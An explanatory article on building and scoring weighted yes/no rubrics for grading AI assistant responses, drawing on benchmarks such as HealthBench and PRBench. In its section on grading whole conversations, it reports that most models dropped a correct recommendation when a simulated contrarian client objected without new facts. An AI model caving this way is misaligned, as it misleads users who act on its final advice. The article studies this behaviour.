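# Weighted yes/no rubrics for grading open-ended AI responses

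## What a weighted yes/no rubric is

A weighted yes/no rubric is a list of criteria for grading open-ended writing, such as an AI assistant's responses. Someone who knows the subject writes the criteria for one particular prompt, listing what a good response should do and usually some things it should not do. A grader, either a person or a language model, reads the response and marks each criterion as met or not met. Each criterion has a weight, which is a number of points that is larger when the criterion matters more, and the points add up to a score.

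Rubrics come from schools and universities, where teachers have long used these scoring guides to make their standards explicit. AI researchers borrowed them for tasks that have no answer key. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, notes that researchers often call them checklists.

### Why open-ended responses are hard to grade

A computer can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known result, or run a program to see whether it works. Much of what people ask an assistant for can't be checked this way. In an invented example, a user asks whether to lend their brother $5,000. In a second message, they say this is most of their emergency savings. In a third, they ask for help deciding and for a message they could send him.

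A good response might lean towards lending or against it. It might suggest lending $1,000 or helping the brother find the money elsewhere, and the message could be warm or brisk. Two excellent responses might not share a sentence. A poor response can look much like a good one because it is fluent, kind and well laid out, even though it fails to consider the savings.

The same problem arises when researchers test advice. *HelpBench* (2026) is a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) of 450 questions about privacy, safety and security. It includes questions with several valid answers, and what counts as accurate changes from one question to the next. *CARTBench* (2026), which tests shopping advice, does not score how well a reply's products match a correct list, because an open-ended need has no single correct list.

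Experts who grade on general impression also disagree with each other. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal writing, describes a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grade had a reliability of .58, where 1 means perfect consistency. Averaging all 17 grades raised it to .96, but hiring 17 experts for every response is impractical. In a more recent German mock exam, 15 or 16 markers graded each script. Every marker had the model solution but no scheme for allocating points, and the highest and lowest grades for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale.

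### Reference answers, ratings and comparisons

The oldest alternative to a rubric is a reference answer. An expert writes one response, and the grader measures how close each new response comes to it. Early software did this by counting shared words, which works badly. Nagl reports that on summaries of legal texts, scores from one popular word-overlap measure correlated with experts' scores at only .13 to .21. A language model does better because it can recognise the same point in different words, but it still has only one answer to compare against. On BenGER, a benchmark of German legal case solutions, the model grader disagreed with human graders most often over presentation and over results reached by a different line of reasoning. If the reference answer in the lending case advises a polite refusal, a thoughtful case for a smaller loan will unfairly lose marks.

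References and rubrics can work together, though. When researchers gave GPT-5 the grading scheme for some German law exams, its agreement with human graders rose more than when they gave it the sample solution, and having both helped most. (The same materials made GPT-5.1 agree less, so this is hardly a law of nature.)

A second option is to ask for an overall rating, say from 1 to 5. Education researchers call this holistic grading, as opposed to analytic grading, which judges each criterion separately. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) notes that holistic grading is faster but gives less information about what went wrong. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) add a finer-grained type of analytic rubric, which they call atomic. Its criteria are so narrow that the grader decides only whether the response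 meets each one, not how well. A weighted yes/no rubric is of this type. Under the strict definition used in education, it would not count as a rubric, because it doesn't describe better and worse performance on each criterion.

Two graders can mean different things by a rating of 3. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a review of studies in health care, found graders who read the same criteria differently and struggled to tell neighbouring categories apart. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) warn in *Autorubric* that a language model's direct scores can bunch on a single value, such as 3 out of 5. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), model graders using a 0-to-5 scale had a reliability of .97 when they judged how similar two sentences were, but only .63 on open-ended questions and .57 on summaries. Human panels using the same scale reached .90 on open-ended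 questions and .93 on summaries. This suggests that a rating scale can work on open-ended material, at least with a panel of people, but that model graders need more structure.

Yes/no questions do appear to make graders agree more. In *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models*, Google researchers compared precise yes/no questions with conventional rating scales on answers about metabolic health. Experts and non-experts agreed with each other more on the yes/no questions, and took about half the time. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, switching from free-form scores to a fixed checklist raised the rank correlation between model graders from 0.35 to 0.82. That checklist allowed half marks, so the gain probably came more from fixing the list before grading than from yes/no verdicts.

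Agreement between graders is also less valuable than it looks. Graders can agree on the wrong thing, and, as Nagl observes, coarse labels produce agreement partly by throwing information away. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used rubric verdicts to train small models. Rating each criterion from 0 to 10 produced better models than yes/no verdicts in 10 of 16 matched comparisons, probably, they suggest, because ratings separate responses that yes/no verdicts leave tied.

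In pairwise comparison, a judge says which of two responses is better overall instead of rating each on a scale, and many such choices add up to a ranking. The psychologist Louis Thurstone observed in 1927 that people compare two things more reliably than they rate one alone. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to him and reports a test in which practising lawyers recovered an intended order of quality far better by comparing responses than by using rubrics. Nobody has to say in advance what makes a response good, which helps with qualities such as tact or persuasive force that experts recognise but find hard to list.

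However, comparing two responses gives only a relative result. If both responses in the lending case ignore the savings, one of them still wins, and the choice alone doesn't show its writer what to fix. A rubric's weakness is that it covers only what its author thought of. A response could be subtly nasty about the brother and still earn full marks if no criterion mentions tone. On balance, the case for a rubric is strongest when someone needs to know what a response got wrong or whether it is good enough to use. The case is much less clear when someone only needs to know which of two responses is better.

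### A rubric for the lending conversation

The rubric below, like the conversation, is invented. The grader applies it to the assistant's reply to the third message and can also see the two earlier messages.

| Label | Criterion: the response... | Points | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | takes account of the savings | +9 | required |
| A2 | supplies a draft message | +8 | required |
| A3 | offers an alternative to lending the full sum | +5 | |
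| A4 | advises written repayment terms if they lend | +5 | |
| A5 | keeps the draft under 150 words | +3 | optional |
| N1 | states as certain that the brother will not repay | -8 | |
| N2 | says relatives owe each other money | -4 | |

A response must meet a required criterion to be acceptable. Meeting an optional criterion improves a response that would be acceptable without it. A3 and A4 are marked neither required nor optional, and a sensible person could argue for either label.

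The rubric deliberately has no criterion for whether the user should lend the money. A response can recommend a loan or a refusal and still earn all 30 positive points, provided it deals with the savings and the other points in the rubric. *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of everyday and professional research tasks, takes the same approach. Its criteria for recommendation tasks test how well a report compares the options and respects the user's constraints, so several different recommendations can pass.

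N1 and N2 are negative criteria. Each describes a flaw, so a response that meets one loses points. This is easy to get wrong because meeting a positive criterion like A1 earns points. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example in which a clinician asks about a haemophilia patient who will not stop bleeding. One criterion, worth minus 10 points, describes a response that fails to direct the user to emergency help. The graded response failed to do this, so it met the criterion and lost 10 points.

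### The basic score and two pass rates

The rubric score is the points a response earns, divided by the positive points available:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i z_i}{\sum_i \max(w_i, 0)}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $z_i$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Negative weights count in the numerator but not the denominator, so a response that meets every positive criterion and shows no flaw scores 1, or 100%, and each flaw lowers the score. A response that met only N1 and N2 would score below zero, at -12 out of 30, which some benchmarks would raise to zero.

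Suppose three assistants reply to the user. The first discusses the savings, a smaller loan and written terms, but leaves out the message. The second discusses the savings and writes a long message, but does nothing else. The third covers everything except the word limit, but also states as fact that the brother will never repay the user.

| Response | Criteria met | Points | Score | Positive criteria met | Meets A1 and A2? |
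|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A1, A3, A4 | 19 | 63% | 3 of 5 | no |
| Second | A1, A2 | 17 | 57% | 2 of 5 | yes |
| Third | A1, A2, A3, A4, N1 | 19 | 63% | 4 of 5 | yes |

The criterion pass rate is the share of criteria that responses meet. Meeting a negative criterion is a failure, so the rate makes sense only if it excludes negative criteria or flips their verdicts. On the positive criteria, the three responses meet 9 out of 15, or 60%. This figure weights all criteria equally, so the word limit counts as much as the savings.

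The response pass rate is the share of responses that meet a stated standard. If the standard is meeting every required criterion, two of the three responses pass, or 67%. The first response fails even though it scores higher than the second. The third has the same score as the first and passes, even though it presents a guess about the brother as fact. If the standard also requires that a response not meet N1, the pass rate for the same responses drops to one in three.

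The score needed to pass varies widely between papers. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) passes advice that earns at least half the rubric points, a threshold fixed in advance. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of long conversations, ranks models by the weighted share of items they meet. To judge whether a response is usable as it stands, it requires every item, because in professional work one wrong amount or forgotten safety constraint can force a person to step in and correct the response. Partial scores can be much higher than full-pass rates. In *iOSWorld* (2026), which tests AI agents on phone tasks, the best agents met most of the criteria even on tasks they failed.

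### HealthBench and its successors

According to Chen and colleagues, researchers mostly judged language models by overall impressions and preferences until about 2023. Lists of separate criteria became more common over the next two years. In 2024, the legal AI company Harvey compiled BigLaw Bench, which had 100 legal tasks with rubrics that awarded points for substance and style and deducted points for fabrications or irrelevant material.

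The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI introduced in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics for 5,000 health conversations, with 48,562 criteria in all and a median of 11 per conversation. Weighted yes/no rubrics existed before HealthBench, but few had been used at this scale. Each criterion carries between -10 and +10 points. A language model, GPT-4.1, judges whether a response meets each criterion, and OpenAI compared its verdicts with physicians' own. A successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 tasks for clinicians, which OpenAI selected from 15,079 conversations (*MDIA*, 2026).

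Other fields soon followed. Nagl finds that since 2025 the leading legal benchmarks have settled on much the same design, in which each task has its own rubric and a language model applies it. PRBench (2025) covers finance as well as law. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) covers research reports, with 2,593 criteria that people both wrote and reviewed. LifeSearch covers everyday life and office work, with 203 tasks and 4,014 criteria (which Wang and colleagues call rubrics) that took over 4,500 hours of human labour. CARTBench has 1,328 criteria for shopping advice.

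HelpBench is probably the closest of these to the lending conversation, since its users bring problems from their own lives. But its criteria cover only privacy, safety and security, so when a user also asked for relationship advice, that part of the response went ungraded.

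## Writing the criteria for a conversation

A rubric for comparing assistants needs more care than the seven rough criteria used to show how scoring works, because one badly worded criterion distorts the score of every response. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes this work in unusual detail. It presents a benchmark of legal and financial questions built at Scale AI, which produces data for training and testing AI. For the benchmark, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria, with 10 to 30 criteria per task. One expert wrote the conversation and rubric for each task, and a second expert edited them. Software then checked the wording, and an independent expert judged the finished criteria.

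### Choosing the experts and collecting the conversations

PRBench's legal contributors all had a law degree. Finance contributors needed a master's degree, the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification or at least six years of experience. Scale AI checked their CVs, tested them, and had them write only on topics they knew well. *ResearchRubrics* uses "expert" more loosely, to mean someone with a strong technical background who is skilled at designing tasks and sticks to familiar subjects.

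The right expert for the lending conversation isn't obvious. A financial planner knows how much money to keep in reserve, but a family therapist probably knows more about how a brother will take a refusal, so a sensible team would ask both.

The PRBench team wanted questions that professionals would care about or that their clients had asked. The questions had to call for analysis or judgement, and the team discouraged exam-style ones. About a quarter of the finance tasks and almost half of the legal ones take a non-expert user's point of view.

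The team also encouraged contributors to hint at where the user lives when location matters. Laws vary from place to place, so this detail helps experts agree on what a good response contains. In the lending case, knowing the user's income or the brother's record of repaying loans would also help them agree.

Adding such detail makes prompts less realistic, though, because real users often leave it out. ResearchRubrics gives an example that starts as a misspelt request to say whether social media is good or bad for us. After two rounds of editing, it asks for an analysis of several areas of society, with positive and negative effects for each and evidence from academic studies. The new version is much easier to grade, but it is hardly the same request. A benchmark of everyday advice should probably keep its prompts closer to what users originally wrote.

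About 30% of PRBench's conversations have more than one turn. To build one, the expert writes a message as the user, one of three openly available models replies, and the expert writes the next message in response. Conversations can have up to 10 turns, but at least three-quarters have only one or two. Each conversation ends with a user message. Each tested model then replies to that message, and the rubric covers only that reply.

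### Drafting the criteria

Akyürek and colleagues gave their experts a short list of rules. The table below applies them to the lending conversation. Every example is invented.

| Rule | Faulty: the response... | Repaired: the response... |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | warns that a spoken loan agreement is never binding | advises the user to put any repayment terms in writing |
| Atomic | offers a smaller loan and drafts a message | offers an alternative to lending the full $5,000; *separately,* supplies a message to the brother |
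| Non-overlapping | warns that the loan would use most of the emergency savings; *separately,* warns that little would remain for emergencies | warns that the loan would use most of the emergency savings; *separately,* suggests a minimum sum to keep in reserve |
| Jointly complete | *(no criterion connects the message to the advice)* | drafts a message that contradicts its own advice (negative) |
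| Objective | is supportive | acknowledges that refusing could hurt the relationship |
| Self-contained | takes account of the savings | states that lending $5,000 would use most of the user's emergency savings |
| Phrased as presence | does not claim that the brother will never repay (+8) | states as certain that the brother will not repay (-8) |

Each criterion should be factually correct. A false criterion is worse than a missing one because it rewards responses that make the same mistake. For example, a criterion might require the response to say that a spoken loan agreement isn't binding. Spoken loan agreements are binding in many places, although they can be hard to prove, so a response that said this would lose points to one that got it wrong.

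An **atomic** criterion tests one thing. If a single criterion requires both a smaller loan and a message, a response that offers only the loan fails it, just as a response that offers neither would. PRBench's published examples don't always follow this rule strictly. In a rubric about keeping a bank's cash reserves above the legal minimum, one 10-point criterion requires all four steps on a list, so a response with three of them earns no points for it. Other criteria in the same rubric require at least two or three items from a list, which is a fair compromise when any of the items will do.

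Good criteria don't overlap. When two criteria cover the same point, a response gains or loses twice for it. PRBench's sample legal rubric concerns a man arrested in New Hampshire for filming a police officer. Three of its criteria, worth 8 points each, reward the argument that the officer could not expect the conversation to stay private. One covers the public setting, one the house, and one both the house and the driveway. A single good sentence could earn most or all of those 24 points. Experts wrote and reviewed this rubric, so overlap is evidently hard to avoid.

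**Jointly complete.** The lending rubric originally had a gap that let a response advise the user to refuse the loan, then draft a message agreeing to it, without losing points. The repaired version describes this contradiction as a flaw, because a positive criterion such as "supplies a message that matches its advice" would make a response with no message lose points twice.

**Objective.** By PRBench's test, a criterion is objective if most readers would agree on whether a given response meets it. Readers will disagree about whether a response is "supportive" but not about whether it mentions the relationship. Replacing the first criterion with the second loses something, though, because a cold response can pass by including one stock sentence about family. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which compares rubrics written by people and by models, concedes that yes/no checklists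 favour what a grader can verify over nuance.

Each criterion should be **self-contained**. The criterion about savings in the original lending rubric broke this rule. To judge whether a response took account of the savings, a grader would have to find the second message, work out why the savings matter, and decide how much discussion is enough. Some graders can't even look up the message. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) gives its model grader only the response and one criterion, without the user's prompt.

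A criterion works better when it describes something the response does than something it avoids. If avoiding the claim that the brother won't repay earns 8 points, a blank response to the lending question scores 8 out of 38, or 21%. Deducting 8 points for making the claim instead gives the blank response zero. Presence is also easier to grade than omission, as the haemophilia criterion in the previous section showed.

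Short examples inside a criterion help too. ResearchRubrics includes a test in which experts and model graders applied the same criteria with and without a few examples in brackets, such as the name of a relevant law. The examples raised agreement between people and models by 1 to 3 points on a 100-point scale when verdicts were yes or no. The gain is small, but adding examples takes little effort. A grader may treat the examples as the only acceptable answers, so the criterion should introduce them with "such as" or "for example".

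### Reviewing and validating them

In PRBench, a second expert in the same field reviews and edits each task and sends feedback to its author. In ResearchRubrics, a second expert sends the work back until it is acceptable, and a third, who took no part in the earlier discussion, makes final adjustments.

In the social media illustration, revision makes one criterion more specific. It begins as "Did it talk about different stuff like politics?" and is worth 1 point. The second expert's version requires the response to identify a few key areas that social media affects, and raises the weight to 5. The final version requires at least five areas of society and gives examples, including mental health and the economy. The middle draft also lists one criterion about laws twice, once for 3 points and once for minus 4. This is presumably a mistake in the illustration, but it is the kind a third reader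 should catch.

After the human edits, PRBench uses an automated check to find departures from the drafting rules, so that the criteria are objective, self-contained and easy to grade. Such software can plausibly spot two requirements joined by "and", or a reference to "the issue above", but it is much less suited to deciding whether a criterion states New Hampshire law correctly. People at Scale AI also read a random sample of tasks for correctness and overall quality.

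Finally, experts who had not written the task judged each criterion in its rubric. They marked "agree" if the criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant to the task, and "disagree" if not. They gave a short written reason either way. They agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

This is good evidence that the listed criteria are mostly sound, but a qualified colleague would still not endorse about 6% of them. PRBench averages 17.6 criteria per task, so roughly one criterion per rubric is doubtful. A doubtful criterion worth 2 points hardly matters, but one worth 10 could change which of two models scores higher.

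The figure does not show that the rubrics are complete, because the experts voted only on existing criteria and an agree-or-disagree vote cannot record a missing one. If the lending rubric had no criterion about the savings, an independent expert could still agree with every other criterion. The rubric would then score 100% on this measure even though it omitted the most important fact in the conversation.

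One way to test for completeness is to have two experts write rubrics separately and compare them. Zhang and colleagues did this for RubricBench, and a senior reviewer then merged the two versions, keeping only the criteria both experts supported. Merging this way is a good way to remove one person's pet concerns, but it also removes anything important that only one expert noticed, so a team worried about gaps should look closely at the discarded criteria.

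Another option is to read real responses and check whether the rubric scores any bad ones highly, though this risks tailoring the criteria to those responses. To avoid this, the RubricBench annotators wrote their criteria without seeing any responses and checked the rubrics against other responses only afterwards, which seems the right order.

### Grading the last reply or the whole conversation

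When a conversation has several turns, a team has to decide which of the assistant's messages the rubric covers. PRBench fixes the conversation in advance and grades one final reply. Every tested model therefore gets the same history, and the experts know what the user has said when they write the criteria. This approach also takes little compute, because each model writes only one response per task.

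The drawback of PRBench's design is that a different model writes the earlier replies, so the tested model can't earn points for what it would have said in them. For example, when the user first asks about lending $5,000, the best reply might be to ask how much they have saved. The tested model can still ask a question in its final reply, and PRBench has a category of criteria on handling uncertainty that covers this, but by then the user may have volunteered the answer.

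The tested model may also have to continue a conversation that already contains a mistake. If an earlier reply assured the user that family members always pay each other back, a good final reply should correct that claim. The rubric writer has to notice the mistake and write a criterion for correcting it.

*PersonaChatBench* takes the other approach. Its finance section uses 97 single-turn questions and their rubrics from PRBench. The tested assistant answers the question, and a language model playing the client then replies or leaves. A conversation can have up to eight assistant messages. The experts wrote their criteria for a single response, so before any conversation took place, the researchers gave each criterion one of three rules for applying it to several responses.

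| Evidence rule | How it works | A lending criterion it would suit |
|---|---|---|
| Any coverage | The assistant earns the points if any of its messages supplies the content | states that lending $5,000 would use most of the user's emergency savings |
| Final position | The assistant earns the points only if it still holds the position at the end | offers an alternative to lending the full $5,000 |
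| Global absence | The assistant loses the points if the flaw appears in any message | states as certain that the brother will not repay |

Most criteria follow the any-coverage rule, but criteria about the recommendation itself follow the final-position rule. The grader must support each verdict with quotations from the conversation, and the researchers discard verdicts whose quotations don't match the text exactly.

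The choice of rule can reverse a verdict. Suppose the assistant warns about the savings in its first message, but when the user insists that the brother is reliable, it replies that in that case the savings are nothing to worry about. The assistant keeps its points for the warning under the "any coverage" rule but loses them under the "final position" rule, which seems fairer to a user who will act on the last thing they read. The rule given for the savings criterion in the table above is therefore questionable, and an author would need to consider the choice for each criterion.

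Global absence is strict in the opposite direction, because an assistant that calls the brother a lost cause and then apologises still receives the full penalty. That is reasonable for a dangerous instruction, which the user might follow before reading the correction, but harsher than necessary for a clumsy remark.

Late reversals are common enough to matter. PersonaChatBench measured them by comparing conversations that ended after the first reply with conversations that continued, and counting how often the assistant lost points it had already earned. This comparison was possible because every simulated client who asked a given assistant a given question received the same first reply. For any-coverage criteria, the true loss should be zero because the first reply is still in the conversation, so the measured loss of 4.4% to 6.0% shows how inconsistent the model grader is.

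Final-position criteria showed a similar loss, 5.1% to 7.1%, with four of the six standard client types. The loss was 16.3% with a sceptical client and 13.4% with a contrarian client, who disagreed on instinct. On one question about protecting an oil producer against falling prices, 17 models first gave the answer that the expert rubric favoured, and 16 of them withdrew it when the contrarian client objected. In the example that the researchers describe in full, the client had offered no new facts.

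PRBench's design can't detect this behaviour, because the tested model has no earlier position of its own to abandon. The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers chose these 97 questions because their scores had varied between clients in earlier runs, and all the clients were language models. Some recommendations that differed from the experts' answer may also have been reasonable.

The most obvious problem with grading the whole conversation is that longer conversations offer more chances to earn points. Clients with an assigned personality raised the average finance score by 1.9 points compared with a neutral client, but nearly all of the gain came from any-coverage criteria, and the final recommendations barely improved. Neutral clients left after the first reply in 60% of conversations, compared with 7% for the others, so assistants talking to the others had more messages in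 which to mention the required items.

The score also depends on the user. PersonaChatBench's health section measures whether an assistant playing a doctor covers the questions it should, and information already in the conversation can count even if the assistant didn't ask for it. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 covered 55% of the expected questions with a private, hurried patient and 90% with a well-informed patient who volunteered test results and scan findings, although the medical facts were the same. Some of that difference comes from the patient rather than the assistant.

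For a benchmark that ranks many models, a fixed history and one graded reply is probably the better default, because it makes the models easier to compare. A team that wants to know whether an assistant asks good questions or gives in under pressure has to let it conduct the conversation. The team should also write some criteria specifically for those behaviours, since criteria borrowed from single replies rarely mention them. Grading only the last message of a live conversation would combine the drawbacks of both approaches, as that message might be just a sign-off such as "Good luck with your brother."

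### Can a model write the criteria?

Having a language model draft the rubric could reduce the main expense, which is expert time. RubricBench tests how well this works. It contains 1,147 pairs of responses, each pair written for the same prompt, with a record of which response people preferred. Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs from existing datasets. In many, the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident in tone.

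Human annotators then wrote a rubric for each prompt, usually with four to six yes/no criteria. A model judge had to pick the better response in each pair under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, and with the human rubric. The table gives the judge's accuracy for four of the seven models in this comparison, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
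|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

For all seven models, human rubrics beat the models' own by 22 to 28 percentage points. The judge stayed the same, so the difference comes from the criteria. Writing more criteria didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%, when it used 32 generated rubrics instead of 4. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two criteria drawn at random from each human rubric, compared with 58.0% with a full rubric of its own.

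Zhang and colleagues compared five methods of generating rubrics and found that the best recovered 53.8% of the human criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. The paper calls these hallucinations, which is too strong, because a criterion can be sensible even if the annotators didn't think of it. The low recovery rate is stronger evidence of a problem, because even the best method missed almost half of the criteria the annotators wrote.

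In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The human rubric rewards a response that asks for the rate. The model's rubric rewards correct arithmetic, so a response that assumes 3% passes and one that asks for the rate fails. The human rubric also penalises a calculation based on a guessed rate, which is open to criticism because many users would be happy with a clearly labelled estimate followed by a question. Still, a rubric that penalises asking is a poor way to grade advice, because the missing facts are often what matters most.

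The 22-to-28-point gap is probably larger than the gap on ordinary tasks. Zhang and colleagues selected pairs that mislead judges who rely on appearances, which is why some models did worse than guessing when they had no rubric. The models in the table are also well behind the best available in late 2026. Two papers from October 2026 are more current.

Tkachenko and colleagues, at the company Handshake AI, improve generated rubrics by testing them on real responses. Their system, Rubricon, collects sample responses from a strong model and a weak one, and drafts five rubrics. For each criterion $c$, it calculates

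$$e(c) = p_{\text{strong}}(c) - p_{\text{weak}}(c)$$

where $p_{\text{strong}}(c)$ and $p_{\text{weak}}(c)$ are the shares of verdicts in which the strong and weak models' responses meet the criterion. If the strong model meets it 80% of the time and the weak model 30%, then $e(c)$ is 0.5. A negative value suggests that the criterion rewards the wrong thing. Rubricon keeps the draft with the highest average value.

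It then looks for gaps in four ways:

- It takes useful criteria from the four rejected drafts.
- It breaks the prompt into separate requirements and adds any that the rubric misses.
- It writes deliberately bad responses and adds criteria for flaws that the rubric overlooks.
- It writes a response intended to meet every criterion, has a model list what is still missing, and turns the omissions into new criteria.

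Finally, it removes criteria with $e(c)$ below -0.10, along with any that an evasive or weak response could satisfy. The last two ways of finding gaps are worth using even for a rubric written by people, because they can reveal missing criteria, which PRBench's agree-or-disagree vote could not.

Tkachenko and colleagues tested the generated rubrics by having eight models respond to each task, then ranking the responses by the generated rubric and by the experts' rubric. The average rank correlation over four benchmarks was 0.428, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, compared with 0.393 for the best competing method. On PRBench the correlation was 0.516, but there the system also received an expert's written reasoning for each task. On RubricBench, Rubricon's rubrics agreed with human preferences 59.8% of the time, even after the researchers excluded pairs with nearly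 equal scores. The PRBench and HealthBench tasks in these tests were all single-turn, so they provide little evidence about longer conversations.

Rubricon also aims to leave out basic criteria that any current model would meet, since these don't help to rank models. That doesn't suit a rubric that also has to decide whether a response is acceptable at all. The lending rubric, for example, should keep the criterion that the response supplies the message the user asked for. Every good assistant might meet it, but the rubric should still check in case one doesn't.

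We can't tell from a correlation of 0.4 or 0.5 what a generated rubric is good for. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an experiment on 105 health questions from HealthBench. GPT-5.6 Terra answered each question, then edited its answer as lightly as possible to meet every criterion in a generated rubric. If the generated rubric captures what experts want, the edited answer should also score higher on the experts' rubric.

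Editing answers to pass a generated rubric mostly did not help them meet more of the expert criteria. With rubrics by Claude Opus 5, the edited answers gained 11% of the expert criteria that the originals had failed. With rubrics by Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, there was no statistically significant gain. Editing answers to fail the generated rubric made them lose 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had previously met. A generated rubric can therefore detect when responses get worse, but it is a weak guide to improving good ones. Opus 5 was a much stronger rubric author than the models in the RubricBench table, so better models alone have not yet solved the problem.

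Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review model-generated rubrics, and they expect this to save a great deal of time. ResearchRubrics rejected generated criteria as a starting point because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever is already on the page. Neither paper directly compares the two approaches. Anchoring is still a serious worry because the generated rubrics missed so many of the human criteria, and an expert who reads a list of 15 plausible criteria may not notice that one is missing.

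It is safer for the expert to write the criteria first and for the model to suggest gaps afterwards. The model should not rewrite the expert's criteria. ResearchRubrics also tested this by having a model expand and rephrase the experts' criteria to make them clearer. Agreement between human and model graders on yes/no verdicts fell by 19 to 22 points, on the same scale as before, probably because the longer wording changed each criterion's meaning or emphasis.

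## Setting weights and marking criteria as required or optional

Even when criteria are well written, their weights can decide which of two imperfect responses is better. Suppose two replies in the lending conversation both supply a message for the brother. One takes account of the savings but writes a long message. The other ignores the savings, offers a smaller loan and keeps the message short. The second reply meets three criteria and the first only two, but the first scores higher under the lending rubric's weights, 17 points to 16.

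When a rubric doesn't say which criteria matter most, model graders tend to count how many each response meets. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests this with pairs of responses where each does better on different criteria, under rubrics that set no priorities. Six openly available models, running without extended reasoning, picked a winner that the rubric didn't support in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such conflicts, depending on the model. In 577 cases the pick stayed the same when the responses swapped places, and it always went to the response that met more criteria, even though the instructions ruled out deciding by majority. In practice, then, leaving out weights makes every criterion count equally.

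### PRBench's six levels

Experts on PRBench first choose one of six levels for each criterion, then give it a nonzero whole number from -10 to +10. The examples below come from the lending rubric, except the one about repetition.

| Level | Points | Meaning | Lending example: the response... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically important | +8 to +10 | Without it, the response doesn't adequately answer the prompt | takes account of the savings (+9) |
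| Important | +4 to +7 | Adds real depth or accuracy, but a response can be acceptable without it | offers an alternative to lending the full sum (+5) |
| Slightly important | +1 to +3 | An optional improvement | keeps the draft under 150 words (+3) |
| Slightly detrimental | -1 to -3 | A minor fault or an irrelevant tangent | repeats the user's story at length (-2) |
| Detrimental | -4 to -7 | A significant error in a response that is still broadly valid | says relatives owe each other money (-4) |
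| Critically detrimental | -8 to -10 | An error that makes the response invalid, harmful or unethical | states as certain that the brother will not repay (-8) |

According to Akyürek and colleagues, choosing the level first encourages experts to reason from the general to the particular and makes their weights less noisy and inconsistent. They offer this as a rationale, not an experimental result, but it is plausible. Two experts could disagree about whether the savings deserve 8 or 9 points but would probably agree that a reply ignoring the savings has failed. Choosing a level records that agreement, and the exact number then makes little difference.

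The definitions also help catch doubtful weights. The lending rubric deducts 8 points for stating as certain that the brother won't repay, which places this flaw among errors that make a response invalid or harmful. That penalty is fair if the whole recommendation depends on the guess, but if the guess is one careless sentence in an otherwise sensible reply, "detrimental" fits better and the penalty should be 4 to 7 points.

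Only the proportions between weights affect the score, because the formula divides by the rubric's own total, so doubling every weight changes nothing. An expert who rates almost everything as critically important therefore produces nearly equal weights. PRBench's sample rubric on bank reserves comes close to this, with its first four criteria worth 10 points each and the next four worth 7. The legal experts used both ends of the scale more often than the finance experts did.

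Tkachenko and colleagues give their rubric-writing model two questions that would also help a human author resist this inflation:

- Could a response fully meet the criterion and still be wrong about the central question? If so, the model should drop the criterion or treat it as minor.
- Could a response reach a correct answer by another valid route and fail the criterion? If so, the model should drop it or lower its importance.

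The bank reserves rubric gives 10 points for stating the liquidity ratio formula. A response could state the formula correctly and still give bad advice about keeping the ratio above the legal minimum, so by the first question this criterion should be minor. That seems right, because someone who asks how to protect the ratio during a market shock presumably knows what it is. By the second question, the lending criterion about written repayment terms is doubtful. A response that makes a good case for refusing the loan has little reason to discuss repayment, but loses 5 points for leaving it out.

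The questions suit prompts with one central question, which personal requests often lack. A reply could include a good message to the brother and still give poor advice about the loan. The first question would then make the message a minor criterion, although the user explicitly asked for it. When a request has several parts, the author should apply the questions to each part separately.

### What "required" can mean

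Calling a criterion required may mean only that it carries a large weight. PRBench, for example, defines "critically important" criteria as those a response must meet, but a response that fails one still earns points for the others it meets.

Rubric authors can also label a criterion "required". In LifeSearch, Wang and colleagues record several properties of each criterion in separate fields. One field states whether the need is explicit in the user's request or only implied. Another marks the criterion as "must have" or "nice to have", and a third gives its weight, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

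Keeping these fields separate is useful because whether the user stated a need doesn't determine whether it is required. The user in the lending case never asks the assistant to consider the savings, so that need is implicit, but it is clearly required. If the user had asked for a message of under 150 words, that need would be explicit but optional, because a 160-word message would still do the job.

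Assigning these labels takes judgement. In one LifeSearch example, a user planning housing and public services in the Chinese city of Kunshan asks for five years of population figures in a table that others can check. The rubric marks the official definition of a resident as explicit and must-have, and links to the sources as implicit and nice-to-have. Another annotator could reasonably disagree about the links, since it is hard to check a table without its sources.

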